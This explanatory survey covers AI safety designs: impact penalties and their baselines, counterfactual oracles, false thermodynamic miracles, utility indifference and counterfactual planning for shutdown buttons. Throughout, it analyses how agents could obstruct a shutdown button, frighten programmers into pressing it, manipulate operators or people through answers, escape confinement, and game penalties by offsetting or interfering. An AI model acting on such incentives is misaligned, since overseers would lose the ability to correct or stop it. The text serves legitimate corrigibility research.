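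Armstrong and Levinstein call such an AI a "probability pump". It raises the probability of a result that people might have achieved anyway. Its advice is the best version of something that a person, a chatbot or a random device could have said. Hidden instructions in the advice now count against the AI, because their effects would be present given X and A but absent given ¬X and A.

The condition may also register differences that the AI did not cause. Suppose the best stock is an oil company in half of all years and a drug company in the other half, and the AI recognises a winning oil company 90% of the time but a winning drug company only 30% of the time. Oil years then make up three quarters of the years in which the AI succeeds, but half of those in which the random device succeeds. R is therefore 0.25, although the AI has no influence over which company wins. The AI could lower R by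 giving worse advice in oil years. Conditioning on success selects the years in which success was easy, just as conditioning on a diet of fruit selected the officers among the sailors. With a counterfactual supposition, we would avoid this by taking the actual year and asking how it would have gone if the random device had named the winning stock.

Another gap is that the formula covers only the years in which the AI succeeds. A plan that ruins the economy whenever the prediction is wrong receives no penalty for doing so, because A is false in those years. The designers could close this gap with a matching penalty for failure that compares the world given X and no announcement with the world given ¬X and no announcement.

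### When success without the agent is improbable

Armstrong and Levinstein want P(A | ¬X) to be "not too low", so that a world with both A and ¬X is not very unusual. One in a thousand is high enough in the stock-picking case. A cure for cancer within a year is much less likely, and the reference world then contains whatever best explains the announcement of a cure.

The designers condition on an announcement because it is easier to define than wealth or health. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the announcement is only loosely connected with what people want, and that an AI whose goal was to cause it would be very dangerous. They argue that it is still a safe measure of success in a world without the AI. Their argument depends on true announcements being much more common than false ones.

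Suppose the chance that researchers cure cancer this year without the AI is one in a million, and the chance that someone announces a cure by mistake or fraud is one in ten thousand. Without the AI, an announced cure would then be genuine only about 1% of the time. The expected number of deaths in the reference world is therefore 99.8, not 80. The penalty is 19.8 for the cure alone and 2.2 for the cure with concealed killings, almost the same as with the never-switched-on baseline. The stock-picking case avoids this problem because anyone can check the closing prices, so false announcements should be much rarer than one in a thousand.

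A genuine cure can also have a strange source. If human researchers have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it and a secret project with a powerful AI has a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance, the cure in the reference world most likely came from the secret project. In that case, the reference world also includes everything else the project's AI did.

The method works best for choices from a short list, where a random device has a fair chance of success. A designer could improve the odds for a harder task by providing a better alternative, such as a team of chemists who will propose a drug if the AI stays off. But the more likely the chemists are to succeed, the less anyone needs the AI.

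### A fixed description of success

Designers could describe a successful world directly instead of calculating how success would come about without the AI. The post *low impact versus low side effects* considers a baseline world, or a set of worlds, with no cancer and no terrible side effects. The probability of a cure without the AI then no longer matters, because designers don't have to work out where the cure came from.

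An AI can match a world without itself by doing nothing, but it may have no way to match a world in which the goal was met. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* used the first point to argue that a penalty need not lead to drastic action. If the task score lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. This guarantee fails when the baseline is a fixed description of success. In the cancer example, an idle AI has a penalty of 20 because people are still dying of cancer, so the penalty gives it a second reason to act.

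The conditional version avoids this problem. An idle AI makes no difference to the world in which researchers find the cure, so its penalty is zero, as it is under the never-switched-on baseline.

An AI that cannot reach a successful world has to choose among ways of falling short, and people might not like its choice. *low impact versus low side effects* gives the example of an AI that takes control of every human brain. This adds a few differences from the baseline, such as metal in people's heads, but lets the AI direct human behaviour to remove many others. Suppose the best available cure lowers deaths only to 90, and the cure alone has a penalty of 10. If brain implants have a disruption of 5 and let the AI force everyone to live healthily, deaths might fall to 80 and the penalty to 5.

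The post also points out that the two approaches weigh the same change differently. If the average temperature on Venus rises by one degree, an AI with a do-nothing baseline should treat this as a disaster, because only an immensely powerful machine could have caused it. An AI that compares its results with a good world should give it little weight, since people would accept slightly warmer weather on Venus in return for a cure. Weighting changes by how much they matter to people gives up a useful sign that the AI has become too powerful.

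### Which other means?

In the cancer example, the cure in the reference world came from ordinary research. Suppose instead that 60% of the cures in that world use self-replicating machinery with a disruption of 50. The reference world then has 80 deaths and an average disruption of 30, which changes the penalties.

| Plan | Difference in deaths | Difference in disruption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
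| Do nothing | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Cure alone | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Cure and 20 concealed killings | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Cure by self-replicating machinery | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The machinery now has the lowest penalty, as it does whenever it accounts for more than half of the cures in the reference world. The goal-met baseline still discourages the killings, but it discourages the machinery only if the other means of reaching the goal are mostly harmless.

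Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with an AI that has to paint all cars pink and otherwise change as little as possible. People will notice that their cars are pink, and nobody wants the AI to interfere with their eyesight to prevent this. The designers might exempt everything that follows from the cars being pink. But the AI could use paint made of tiny pink machines that keep replicating after covering the cars, and the exemption would cover the replication too. The designers could exempt only the acceptable consequences, but then they would have to tell the AI which consequences are acceptable, which low-impact research was supposed to avoid.

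He considers a rule based on what typically happens when someone completes the task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the colour, while only a few release self-replicating machines. The rule would penalise the AI heavily for unusual consequences but not for the usual ones.

Someone still has to define "most". If there are ten brands of pink paint and a thousand possible designs for a replicating machine, counting each option equally makes replication the typical outcome. Weighting each method by how likely people are to use it gives the intended answer for cars, because people use paint. This weighting gives little guidance for a task nobody can yet do, such as making Yudkowsky's two identical strawberries.

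Yudkowsky's counterexample is an AI that has to shut down a nuclear power plant. People want it to err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity. If a typical shutdown releases a small amount, a plan that releases none incurs a penalty for being different, so the AI might let some radioactivity escape to match the reference world. Penalizing only releases above the usual amount would solve this case, but the designers would have to specify that less radioactivity is better. For a different quantity, such as the supply of clean water, less would be worse.

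Yudkowsky suggests that an impact measure could help human operators check a plan even if no general rule can separate acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones. The AI would list the plan's largest effects, and the operators would approve those they wanted, such as people noticing that they feel healthier. A particular task may have only a few effects that need approval. However, the AI would have a reason to influence what the operators approved.

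Armstrong and Levinstein avoid part of the problem by building the alternative means of success. In their stock-picking case, a real random device would choose a stock if the AI failed to start. The AI therefore only has to consider a lucky pick from a known list, rather than every way its owners might get rich. This approach isn't available to a designer who wants a cure for cancer, because there is no comparable device.

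### Why the supposition belongs in the penalty

Changing the task score is another way to discourage offsetting. Vika would keep a do-nothing baseline and reward the agent for every state in which the task remains done. An agent that puts the vase back on the belt then loses its reward when the vase breaks. This works for the vase because offsetting undoes the task. In the cancer example, the AI can kill 20 people while the cure still works, so a reward for keeping cancer cured does not discourage the killings. The designers would also have to include the lower death rate in the task score.

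For an agent that receives its reward only once, Vika suggests restarting the do-nothing baseline when it receives the reward. After the AI delivers the cure and is rewarded, the baseline becomes a world that has the cure and in which the AI does nothing more. The AI then gains nothing by killing people later. Unlike the goal-met baseline, this method does not require imagining another source for the cure.

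With a goal-met baseline, the AI should suppose that the goal will be met anyway only when it calculates the penalty R. It should still calculate the task score u from its actual beliefs, which are that people will go on dying of cancer unless it acts. The cure alone therefore has a score of 1, and doing nothing has at most 0.

If the AI also used the supposition to calculate u, it would expect a cure whether or not it acted, so every plan, including doing nothing, would have a task score of 1. Acting could add to the penalty but not to the task score, so the AI would have no reason to look for a cure. Armstrong and Levinstein do have the two AIs that aim a laser plan with a false supposition, but each supposes that the other is off, so it still has a reason to do its own part.

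## Agents that plan for a world they know is not the actual one

An agent can act as if something were true without believing it. Someone with a ticket to an outdoor concert may expect rain to cancel it and still pack sunglasses, because what she packs for the concert matters only if the day is dry. Armstrong used the same reasoning to design an AI that plans as if an event were certain, even though it knows the event is almost impossible.

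### Utility that varies in only one case

Let W be an improbable event, such as the molecules of a gas happening to overwrite a signal that passes through it. The designers give the agent a utility of u if W occurs and a constant, C, if it does not. The expected utility of an action a is then

P(W) × E(u | W, a) + (1 − P(W)) × C

where E(u | W, a) is the expected value of u if W occurs and the agent takes action a. If the agent cannot influence W, the second term is the same for every action, so it never affects which action scores highest. The first term multiplies E(u | W, a) by a positive number that is also the same for every action. The agent therefore ranks its actions by E(u | W, a) alone, just as an agent that was certain of W would. The ranking is the same whether W has a probability of one half or one in a trillion, as long as the probability is above zero.

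Designers could try to produce the same behaviour by giving the agent a false belief, but evidence tends to correct such beliefs. An agent that starts out believing a fair coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads will move its estimate towards one half as it learns more about the coin, whereas an agent that gets twice the reward when the coin lands heads will keep acting as if the chance were two thirds. A false belief that no evidence can change causes stranger behaviour. Armstrong imagines an agent that gives zero probability to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home, and after the assassination it would have dismissed the films and witnesses as part of a conspiracy.

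Armstrong named his technique "false thermodynamic miracles" after an example with two AIs. The designers send a 100-bit code down a wire to switch on the second AI. The first AI's utility varies only if the gas around the wire overwrites the code with random bits. Random bits would match the code about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so the first AI plans as if the second will stay off. In reality, the code almost certainly gets through and the second AI switches on.

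When the first AI observes this, its actions can affect its utility only if the gas happened to replace the code with an identical one. From then on, it plans as if that coincidence had happened and the second AI were on. It could foresee this reversal from the start, but the reversal does not change its earlier plans, because its utility is constant in nearly all the futures where the reversal happens.

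The derivation fails if the agent can influence W. Suppose C is 0 and W has a probability of one in a million. A plan that scores 1 given W has an expected utility of 0.000001. A plan that scores 0.6 given W but doubles the probability of W has an expected utility of 0.0000012, so the agent prefers it. Armstrong therefore ties W to noise or a quantum measurement, which even a very capable agent should not be able to control.

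### Harm in the case that almost always happens

The agent's indifference to worlds without W can lead it to do great harm. Suppose again that W has a probability of one in a million and C is 0. Action A scores 1 if W occurs and does great harm otherwise. Action B scores 0.9 if W occurs and does no harm in either case. The agent calculates an expected utility of 0.000001 for A and 0.0000009 for B, so it chooses A. The harm then occurs 999,999 times in a million. If the designers would value that harm at −1,000, the expected value to them is about −1,000 for A and about 0 for B. Changing C does not help, because it adds the same amount to both actions.

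A commenter on Armstrong's proposal objected that such an agent would trade away anything in the ordinary world for a gain in the improbable one, and would presumably try to escape if its designers had confined it to a box. Another commenter replied that the proposal is a way to see what an AI would do under a false supposition, not a way to confine it, and that the original AI would be just as likely to try to escape.

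That reply is right about an AI whose u leaves out the harm, because that AI would be dangerous with or without the supposition. But if u includes the harm, the original AI would choose B, and the change to its utility makes it choose A. The technique is therefore safest where something else limits what the agent can do in the ordinary world.

### Answers that nobody will read

An *oracle* is an AI that can act only by answering questions. Its answers may still be dangerous if it can use them to manipulate people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the AI, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Their *counterfactual oracle* is meant to be useful even under this assumption.

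After the oracle writes its answer, a random event, E, occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it. If E does not occur, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before people read the answer. If E occurs, nobody sees the answer, but an automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the true result and rewards the oracle for accuracy. E takes the place of W, so the oracle answers as if nobody would read what it writes.

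The accuracy reward is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives an honest estimate the highest expected score. If F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer, one such rule is −(F − o)². Suppose a share price is equally likely to end at 90 or 110 if nobody reads the answer. The expected score is −100 for an answer of 100 and −200 for an answer of 90. The best answer is the average, E(F | E). Since nobody reads an erased answer, the oracle cannot raise its score by writing something that moves the price.

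Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased so that nobody could read it, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people could read the prediction, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 7.8.

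The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the others. This was intended, because the network was learning to predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction. A predictor rewarded for accuracy when people do read its prediction would do best to announce 10.5 for the same company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The experiment shows this difference, but it does not test whether the design restrains a system capable of manipulating people.

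The network learned only from erasures. If one question in a thousand leads to an erasure, collecting a thousand training examples takes about a million questions. The designers also have to make sure the question still gets an answer after an erasure. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone will test the treatment even when the prediction is erased.

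Asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure would defeat the purpose of the design. The first oracle could foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. If that answer could move the share price, the first oracle would be predicting a price subject to an oracle's influence.

A commenter objected that an oracle that supposes its answer will be erased might also suppose that people can read the answer by some other route, and might then try to manipulate them. Armstrong replied that such a route is very improbable given an erasure, so the oracle will ignore it unless it sees evidence that someone has read the answer. The oracle shuts down before it could see such evidence.

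The design removes the incentive to influence people through the answer, while the box limits the scale of the oracle's actions. If it had an internet connection, the same AI could bankrupt a company to make its share price easier to predict. The reward also gives the oracle no reason to withhold an accurate answer that would do harm once people read it.

### Indifference to a shutdown button

An agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it stays on, so it has a reason to keep people away from its shutdown button. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue against adding a penalty for blocking the button or deceiving the programmers. The agent would still gain from influencing the programmers, so it would look for methods the penalty did not cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster because its heating coil burns the bread. They would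 rather build an agent that has no such incentive.

In the model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent receives its ordinary utility. If they press it, the agent receives c for shutting down and less for doing anything else. The table gives the expected utility of three first actions, using invented numbers.

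| First action | Utility if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility, c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Obstruct the button | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Alarm the programmers | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

When c is 0, the agent does best by obstructing the button. When c is 20, it does best by frightening the programmers into pressing it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. Soares and colleagues prove that the first problem arises in general when c is too low, and the second when c is too high. In their simple model, setting c to the highest utility the agent can get without a press removes both incentives. That value is 10 in the table, and the agent then works normally.

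Designers would have trouble setting c by hand for a more capable agent. As the LessWrong page *utility indifference* explains, they cannot foresee the best plan the agent will find, so they cannot make the two outcomes equally attractive in advance. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed having the agent calculate the compensation. For every future in which a chosen event happens, the agent's utility u becomes

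v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here E₁ is the set of futures in which the event happens, and E₀ is the set in which it does not, given the same prior history. U is the average utility of each set. In the table, the compensation makes the utility of a press 10 after normal work and 9 after either of the other actions. The three actions then have expected utilities of 10, 9 and 9, whatever the chance of a press.

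The agent therefore ranks its actions by what would follow if nobody pressed the button. This is the same result as with W, the event that nobody presses. The compensation has an advantage over a constant C because it makes a press and no press worth the same after any given action, so the agent gains nothing by making either more likely.

Armstrong's original example is an AI with explosives attached, watched by a person with a finger on the detonator. The AI would normally have to seize the detonator before turning against people. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would probably leave the detonator alone, since a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

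He recommends linking the explosion to a quantum measurement that will almost certainly set it off. If the AI could work out in advance that the explosion was certain, calculating the compensation would mean dividing zero by zero. An AI that redesigns itself might keep its indifference to the explosion but raise the value it places on turning against people in other situations.

As with MIRI's suspend button, the agent has no reason to keep the button working, so it would skip maintenance that reduced its ordinary utility by even 0.01 units. This conflicts with Soares and colleagues' requirement that an agent repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about them. They also require any new agents it builds to obey shutdown commands. None of the proposals they consider meets all their conditions.

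Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the remaining task the "switch problem" and describes it as open. The task is to make an agent preserve the button and the behaviour it triggers, without trying to cause or prevent a press.

Even a perfect solution would not limit the scale of what the agent does before someone presses the button. An indifferent broom could still flood the workshop. To stop the broom, someone would have to notice the flood in time and be able to reach the button.

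### A planning world in which the button does nothing

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) changes the agent's world model instead of its utility. It describes the agent with two diagrams. One shows the *learning world*, the real environment where the agent acts and gathers observations. The other shows the *planning world*, a simulation the agent builds from those observations. At each step, the agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real environment.

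People can press a stop button in both worlds. In the actual world, pressing it puts the agent into a stop mode, in which it takes only no-ops. In the planning world, pressing it doesn't affect the agent's ability to act. Preventing a press therefore doesn't raise a plan's score by keeping the agent running, so the agent has no direct incentive to interfere with the button.

The programmers write the overall structure of the planning world themselves, to guard against a learning agent discovering what the button really does and correcting that world. The learning system only fills in how the environment responds to actions. It can learn that people sometimes press the button, but in the planning world a press still has no effect on the simulated agent.

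A serious learning error could still give the agent a reason to prevent the button from being pressed, for example if it wrongly learned that pressing the button would blow up its paper clip factory.

Holtman argues that anyone who expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to see the button as an obstacle to its goal is confusing the simulated world with the actual one. The reward function applies only to the simulated agent, for which the button is no obstacle. The actual agent just carries out the actions that the simulation selects.

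Indirect incentives remain. In Holtman's example, an agent rewarded for making paper clips considers threatening to kill people unless they help. The simulated people behave like real people, so they may be more likely to give in if the agent first blocks their access to the stop button. The agent would then block the real button too. This incentive disappears if people in the simulation always reach the button first. Holtman also warns that the agent could damage its safety mechanisms for an unrelated reason, because of a mistake in what it has learned, or while trying random actions to learn more. He therefore recommends several independent safeguards.

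The harm in the A and B example can also occur here. Suppose an agent can make a chemical using either a fast reaction that explodes unless the agent adjusts the temperature every minute, or a slower one that is safe to leave. In the planning world, the agent is always there to adjust the temperature, so it chooses the fast reaction. If someone presses the real button, the reaction explodes. Holtman suggests that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown procedure instead of taking no-ops. That would prevent the explosion if the procedure included cooling the reaction.

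The stop button does not limit the scale of the agent's plans, but Holtman adds two automatic stopping rules. One stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. The other stops it if the expected utility of its best plan exceeds a threshold, which could happen if the agent suddenly became much more powerful. These rules are also missing from the planning world, so the agent has no direct incentive to disable them. The second rule might stop a plan to turn the whole Earth into paper clips, but it would not stop a harmful plan whose expected utility is below the threshold.

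Holtman also describes an agent whose planning world ends after a fixed number of steps, although the actual agent keeps running. Such an agent has no reason to devote resources to new capabilities that would be useful only after that point. This limits the scale of its plans more directly, but the agent also ignores any damage that appears after its planning world ends.

### Alice, Bob and the laser

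Armstrong and Levinstein combine a false supposition with an impact penalty. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth, but a single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser because saving the Earth is an enormous change. They therefore have one AI, Alice, provide the correct x-coordinate and another, Bob, provide the correct y-coordinate.

Alice's utility and her penalty depend only on worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody provides the y-coordinate, so the laser misses no matter what Alice does. Providing the correct x-coordinate therefore completes her task with very little impact. Bob reasons the same way about worlds in which Alice is off. If each AI independently has a 99% chance of being turned on, both will be on about 98% of the time. The laser then receives both coordinates and deflects the asteroid.

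Without the supposition, the penalty would give each AI an incentive to withhold its coordinate. The penalty limits the scale of each AI's actions, which the other three designs do not do. If Alice escaped and began building factories, her impact would be large even with Bob off, so the penalty would count it. But the penalty does not cover harm that occurs only when Bob is on. Alice could, for example, build a robot that gives the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if he is on.

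The design also relies on two actions having little impact separately but a very large impact together, an effect that could be dangerous elsewhere. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs might change the world a great deal without any of them intending it. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and messages, but describe this as a patch, not a general solution.

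The plan also fails if Alice and Bob can see each other. Alice would have to explain Bob's activity while assuming he is off, and Armstrong and Levinstein doubt she would keep aiming the laser as intended.

A false thermodynamic miracle would give Alice a definite explanation for why Bob is working, but it would not make the plan work. Suppose her utility varies only when noise overwrites Bob's start code. Once she sees him working, she plans as if the noise had reproduced the code by chance and he were on. She expects him to provide the correct y-coordinate, so her correct x-coordinate would save the Earth. If her penalty counts this as a large impact, she has a reason to give the wrong number.

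Armstrong and Levinstein consider having the AIs learn general rules that still apply after they notice each other. While assuming that Bob is off, Alice might learn "don't take over the world" or "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes". She could then write these rules into a second machine that goes out and helps aim the laser.

The rules might forbid too much. A machine that has learned to avoid every large change might refuse to provide the coordinate once it knows the laser will work. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest designing the penalty to allow for a successful deflection, as they do for an announced success in the stock market example.

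They find it harder to exclude rules that work only in the supposed world. Let X now be the event that the other AI is on. Their example is the concept "nothing happens if not-X, nuclear war if X". In a world where the other AI is off, this concept describes perfectly low-impact behaviour, so no check in that world would distinguish it from a rule that is safe in both cases.

The concept looks artificial because it joins two unrelated outcomes, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude all such concepts. They compare the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". "Grue" seems unnatural because its definition mentions a date,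 but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green".

Armstrong later suggested a test for the laser case. A very capable observer would study Alice's output, knowing that she was making some assumption but not which one. If the observer could not work out that it mattered whether Bob was on or off, any machine Alice had designed would probably behave the same way in both cases. Armstrong considered the idea unfinished. A machine could pass this test and still cause harm in a situation Alice had not foreseen, because she would have planned only for a world without Bob.

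## Doing nothing as the reference in a sequence of actions

Armstrong's penalty depends on one event, the failure of a start signal. But a household robot chooses a new action about every second, so "doing nothing" could mean that it never acted or that it held still for the last second, and these two readings lead to different behaviour.

### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty at every time step, in proportion to the difference between the state the agent has reached and a baseline state. Let s(t, k) be the state at time t if the agent chooses its own first k actions and takes only no-ops after that. The actual state is then s(t, t), and the three baselines they compare are:

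- **Starting-state baseline:** s(0, 0), the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction baseline:** s(t, 0), the world as it would be now if the agent had taken only no-ops from the start.
- **Stepwise inaction baseline:** s(t, t−1), the world as it would be now if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its latest action.

After a robot has worked for an hour, the starting-state baseline is the world as it was an hour earlier. The inaction baseline is a prediction of how that hour would have gone if the robot had done nothing. The stepwise baseline replaces only the robot's last action with doing nothing.

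The inaction baseline is close to Armstrong's never-switched-on baseline, but Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. In the inaction baseline, people walk around an idle robot that blocks a doorway, but if nobody had switched the robot on, it might still be in its cupboard.

None of the three baselines is meant to show how the agent should behave. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the baseline as what happens by default, which may be bad. It serves to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also distinguishes a reference point for measuring impact from a standard for judging performance.

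### The vase on the belt

In the first of two examples from Krakovna and colleagues, described earlier, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The table shows a small version in which a vase left on the belt breaks after two time steps. The agent takes the vase off with its first action, then either leaves it alone or puts it back with its second.

| Time | Actual: left off | Actual: put back | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise: left off | Stepwise: put back |
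|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On belt | On belt | On belt | On belt | – | – |
| 1 | Off belt | Off belt | On belt | On belt | On belt | On belt |
| 2 | Off belt | On belt | On belt | Broken | Off belt | Off belt |
| 3 | Off belt | On belt | On belt | Broken | Off belt | On belt |
| 4 | Off belt | Broken | On belt | Broken | Off belt | Broken |
| 5 | Off belt | Broken | On belt | Broken | Off belt | Broken |

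Suppose the penalty is one point for each time step when the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. The agent has collected its reward by time 1 in either case, so only the penalty can affect what it does next.

With the starting-state baseline, the agent gets no penalty for leaving the vase off and a penalty of 2 points by time 5 for putting it back, so it leaves the vase off, as the designers want. With the inaction baseline, the penalty for leaving the vase off is 4 points, because the vase would have broken at time 2 without the agent. The penalty for putting it back is only 2, so the agent does better by letting the vase break. The difference grows with time, and over the 20 steps of an episode in Krakovna and colleagues' version, the penalties would be 19 for leaving the vase off and 2 for putting it back.

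With the stepwise baseline, neither plan incurs a penalty. Once the vase is off the belt, the default is that it stays off, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But putting it back also incurs no penalty, even though this destroys the vase. This fault comes from comparing only the present states, and inaction rollouts, described below, correct it.

### The dish that someone is about to eat

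The second belt, in a sushi restaurant, carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent has an unrelated task, which is to reach a particular square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it steps into the dish's path and pushes the dish off the belt. In this table, the dish reaches the customer after two time steps, and an agent that pushes it off does so with its first action.

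| Time | Actual: ignored | Actual: pushed off | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise: ignored | Stepwise: pushed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On belt | On belt | On belt | On belt | – | – |
| 1 | On belt | Off belt | On belt | On belt | On belt | On belt |
| 2 | Eaten | Off belt | On belt | Eaten | Eaten | Off belt |
| 3 | Eaten | Off belt | On belt | Eaten | Eaten | Off belt |

The penalty is now one point for every time step at which the sushi is eaten in one world but not in the other. With the starting-state baseline, an agent that ignores the dish loses 2 points by time 3 because a customer ate the sushi. The agent can avoid this loss by pushing the dish off the belt. This is called *interference*, which means stopping a change that other people or the environment would have made.

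The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere, since the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. The agent loses no points for ignoring the dish and 2 points for pushing it off. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses no points under either plan, so it also has no reason to interfere.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test. The test removes the task reward and keeps only the penalty, or whatever other term is supposed to prevent side effects. If the agent can then score higher than it would by following the baseline policy, such as taking only no-ops, the term creates an incentive to interfere. The starting-state baseline fails this test in the restaurant, where an idle agent loses 2 points and an agent that pushes the dish away loses none. The inaction baseline passes in any world without chance events. In such a world, an idle agent is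 always in the baseline state, so its penalty is zero, the lowest possible.

Leaving out the baseline does not help. Krakovna explained on AXRP that an agent rewarded simply for keeping many future states reachable has a reason to take a sandwich from someone who is about to eat it, because eating the sandwich would prevent the agent from doing anything with it later.

Chance events are harder to handle. Krakovna described a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the agent compares the actual world with an average of the possible baseline worlds, the sushi remains uneaten in 90% of that average. When the person walks in, letting them eat therefore has a penalty of 0.9, and stopping them has a penalty of 0.1. The agent should instead compare the actual world with the baseline world in which the same person walked in. In a simulation, designers can do this by using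 the same random numbers for both worlds. Krakovna found this unsatisfying because it is unclear what would replace the random numbers outside a simulation.

Lindner and colleagues also see a problem with comparing particular worlds. As in the hurricane example, two specific histories soon differ in ways that have little to do with how careful the agent was, and changing a single action, as the stepwise baseline does, can be enough to cause this. They propose returning to probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, and comparing how likely each state is under the agent's actions and under the baseline actions. In the restaurant example, a plan to do nothing would then incur no penalty, since the chance that someone eats the sushi is 10% either way. But once the agent has seen the person come in, it has to carry that observation over into the baseline, and deciding which observations to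 carry over is the counterfactual problem again. They knew of no impact penalty that implemented their proposal.

### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline gave no penalty for putting the vase back on the belt. At time 2 the vase was whole in both the actual world and the baseline, because it had not yet reached the end of the belt. By time 4 it was broken in both, because the baseline now included the agent's decision to put it back, so the breakage never appeared as a difference. An agent could also drop a vase from a tall building without penalty, because the vase is still whole as it falls, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the drop.

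An *inaction rollout* is a simulated run of no-ops used to predict what an action will lead to. After each action, the agent runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the stepwise baseline state. It then compares s(t+k, t), the world if it stops now, with s(t+k, t−1), the world if it had stopped one action earlier, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Krakovna and colleagues combine the comparisons at all later times, giving less weight to distant ones. For a simple measure of difference, d, the penalty for the action at time t is

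R = (1 − γ) × [d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

where dₖ is the difference between the rollouts k steps ahead, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ scales the total so that a difference lasting from now on for ever has a penalty of exactly 1.

Take γ = 0.9 and let d be 1 when the vase is whole in one rollout and broken in the other. When the agent puts the vase back, the first rollout has the vase on the belt now and one step from now, and broken from the second step on. In the second rollout, the vase stays off the belt and never breaks. So d₀ and d₁ are 0, every later d is 1, and

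R = 0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.1 × 0.81 / 0.1 = 0.81

The agent now has a clear reason to leave the vase off. Taking it off also carries a penalty, of 0.9, because the vase would have broken one step later. The agent incurs this penalty once, when it earns the reward, and cannot recover any of it. The total penalty is therefore 0.9 if the agent leaves the vase off and 1.71 if it puts the vase back. In the restaurant, the penalty is 0.9 for pushing the dish away and still zero for ignoring it.

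Alexander Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise baseline, compare the two rollouts at only one later time. This is easier to compute, but it misses any effect that comes after the chosen time. If the agent looked one step ahead, putting the vase back would still have a penalty of zero.

A rollout can also count harm that will never happen. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout simulates only no-ops after the agent leaves the ground, so it omits anything the agent would do to land safely. The penalty then includes a bad fall even if the agent would have landed well. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

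That suggestion makes the stepwise baseline more like the inaction baseline. Naiff and Goel point out that if an agent chooses a policy for the next several steps and compares the result with the same number of no-ops, it is using an inaction baseline that starts now and ends when the policy does. Within that period, the agent can lower its penalty by undoing its own effects, and the penalty does not include anything that happens afterward.

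### Undoing damage and undoing the task

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline is not a complete fix. Krakovna and colleagues favoured it in the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, but a year later, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, they recommended the inaction baseline instead. They based this on the earlier example of a robot that has to open the front door on its way to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

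The next table covers only whether the vase is whole, with γ = 0.9 as before. The inaction penalty is again one point for each time step when the vase's condition differs from the baseline.

| Step | First plan | Stepwise with rollouts | Inaction | Second plan | Stepwise with rollouts | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the door | 0.9 | 0 | Open the door | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | Leave it open | 0 | 1 | Close the door | 1 | 0 |
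| 3 | Go to the store | 0 | 1 | Go to the store | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.9** | **2** | | **1.9** | **0** |

With rollouts, the robot receives a penalty of 0.9 under the stepwise baseline when it opens the door, because the simulated run of no-ops ends with a broken vase. But it receives this penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it saves the vase, which departs from the default and adds another point to the penalty. A penalty that counted only losses would remove that extra point but still give the robot no reason to save the vase.

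The inaction baseline is a house with a closed door and an intact vase. The robot can match it only by closing the door.

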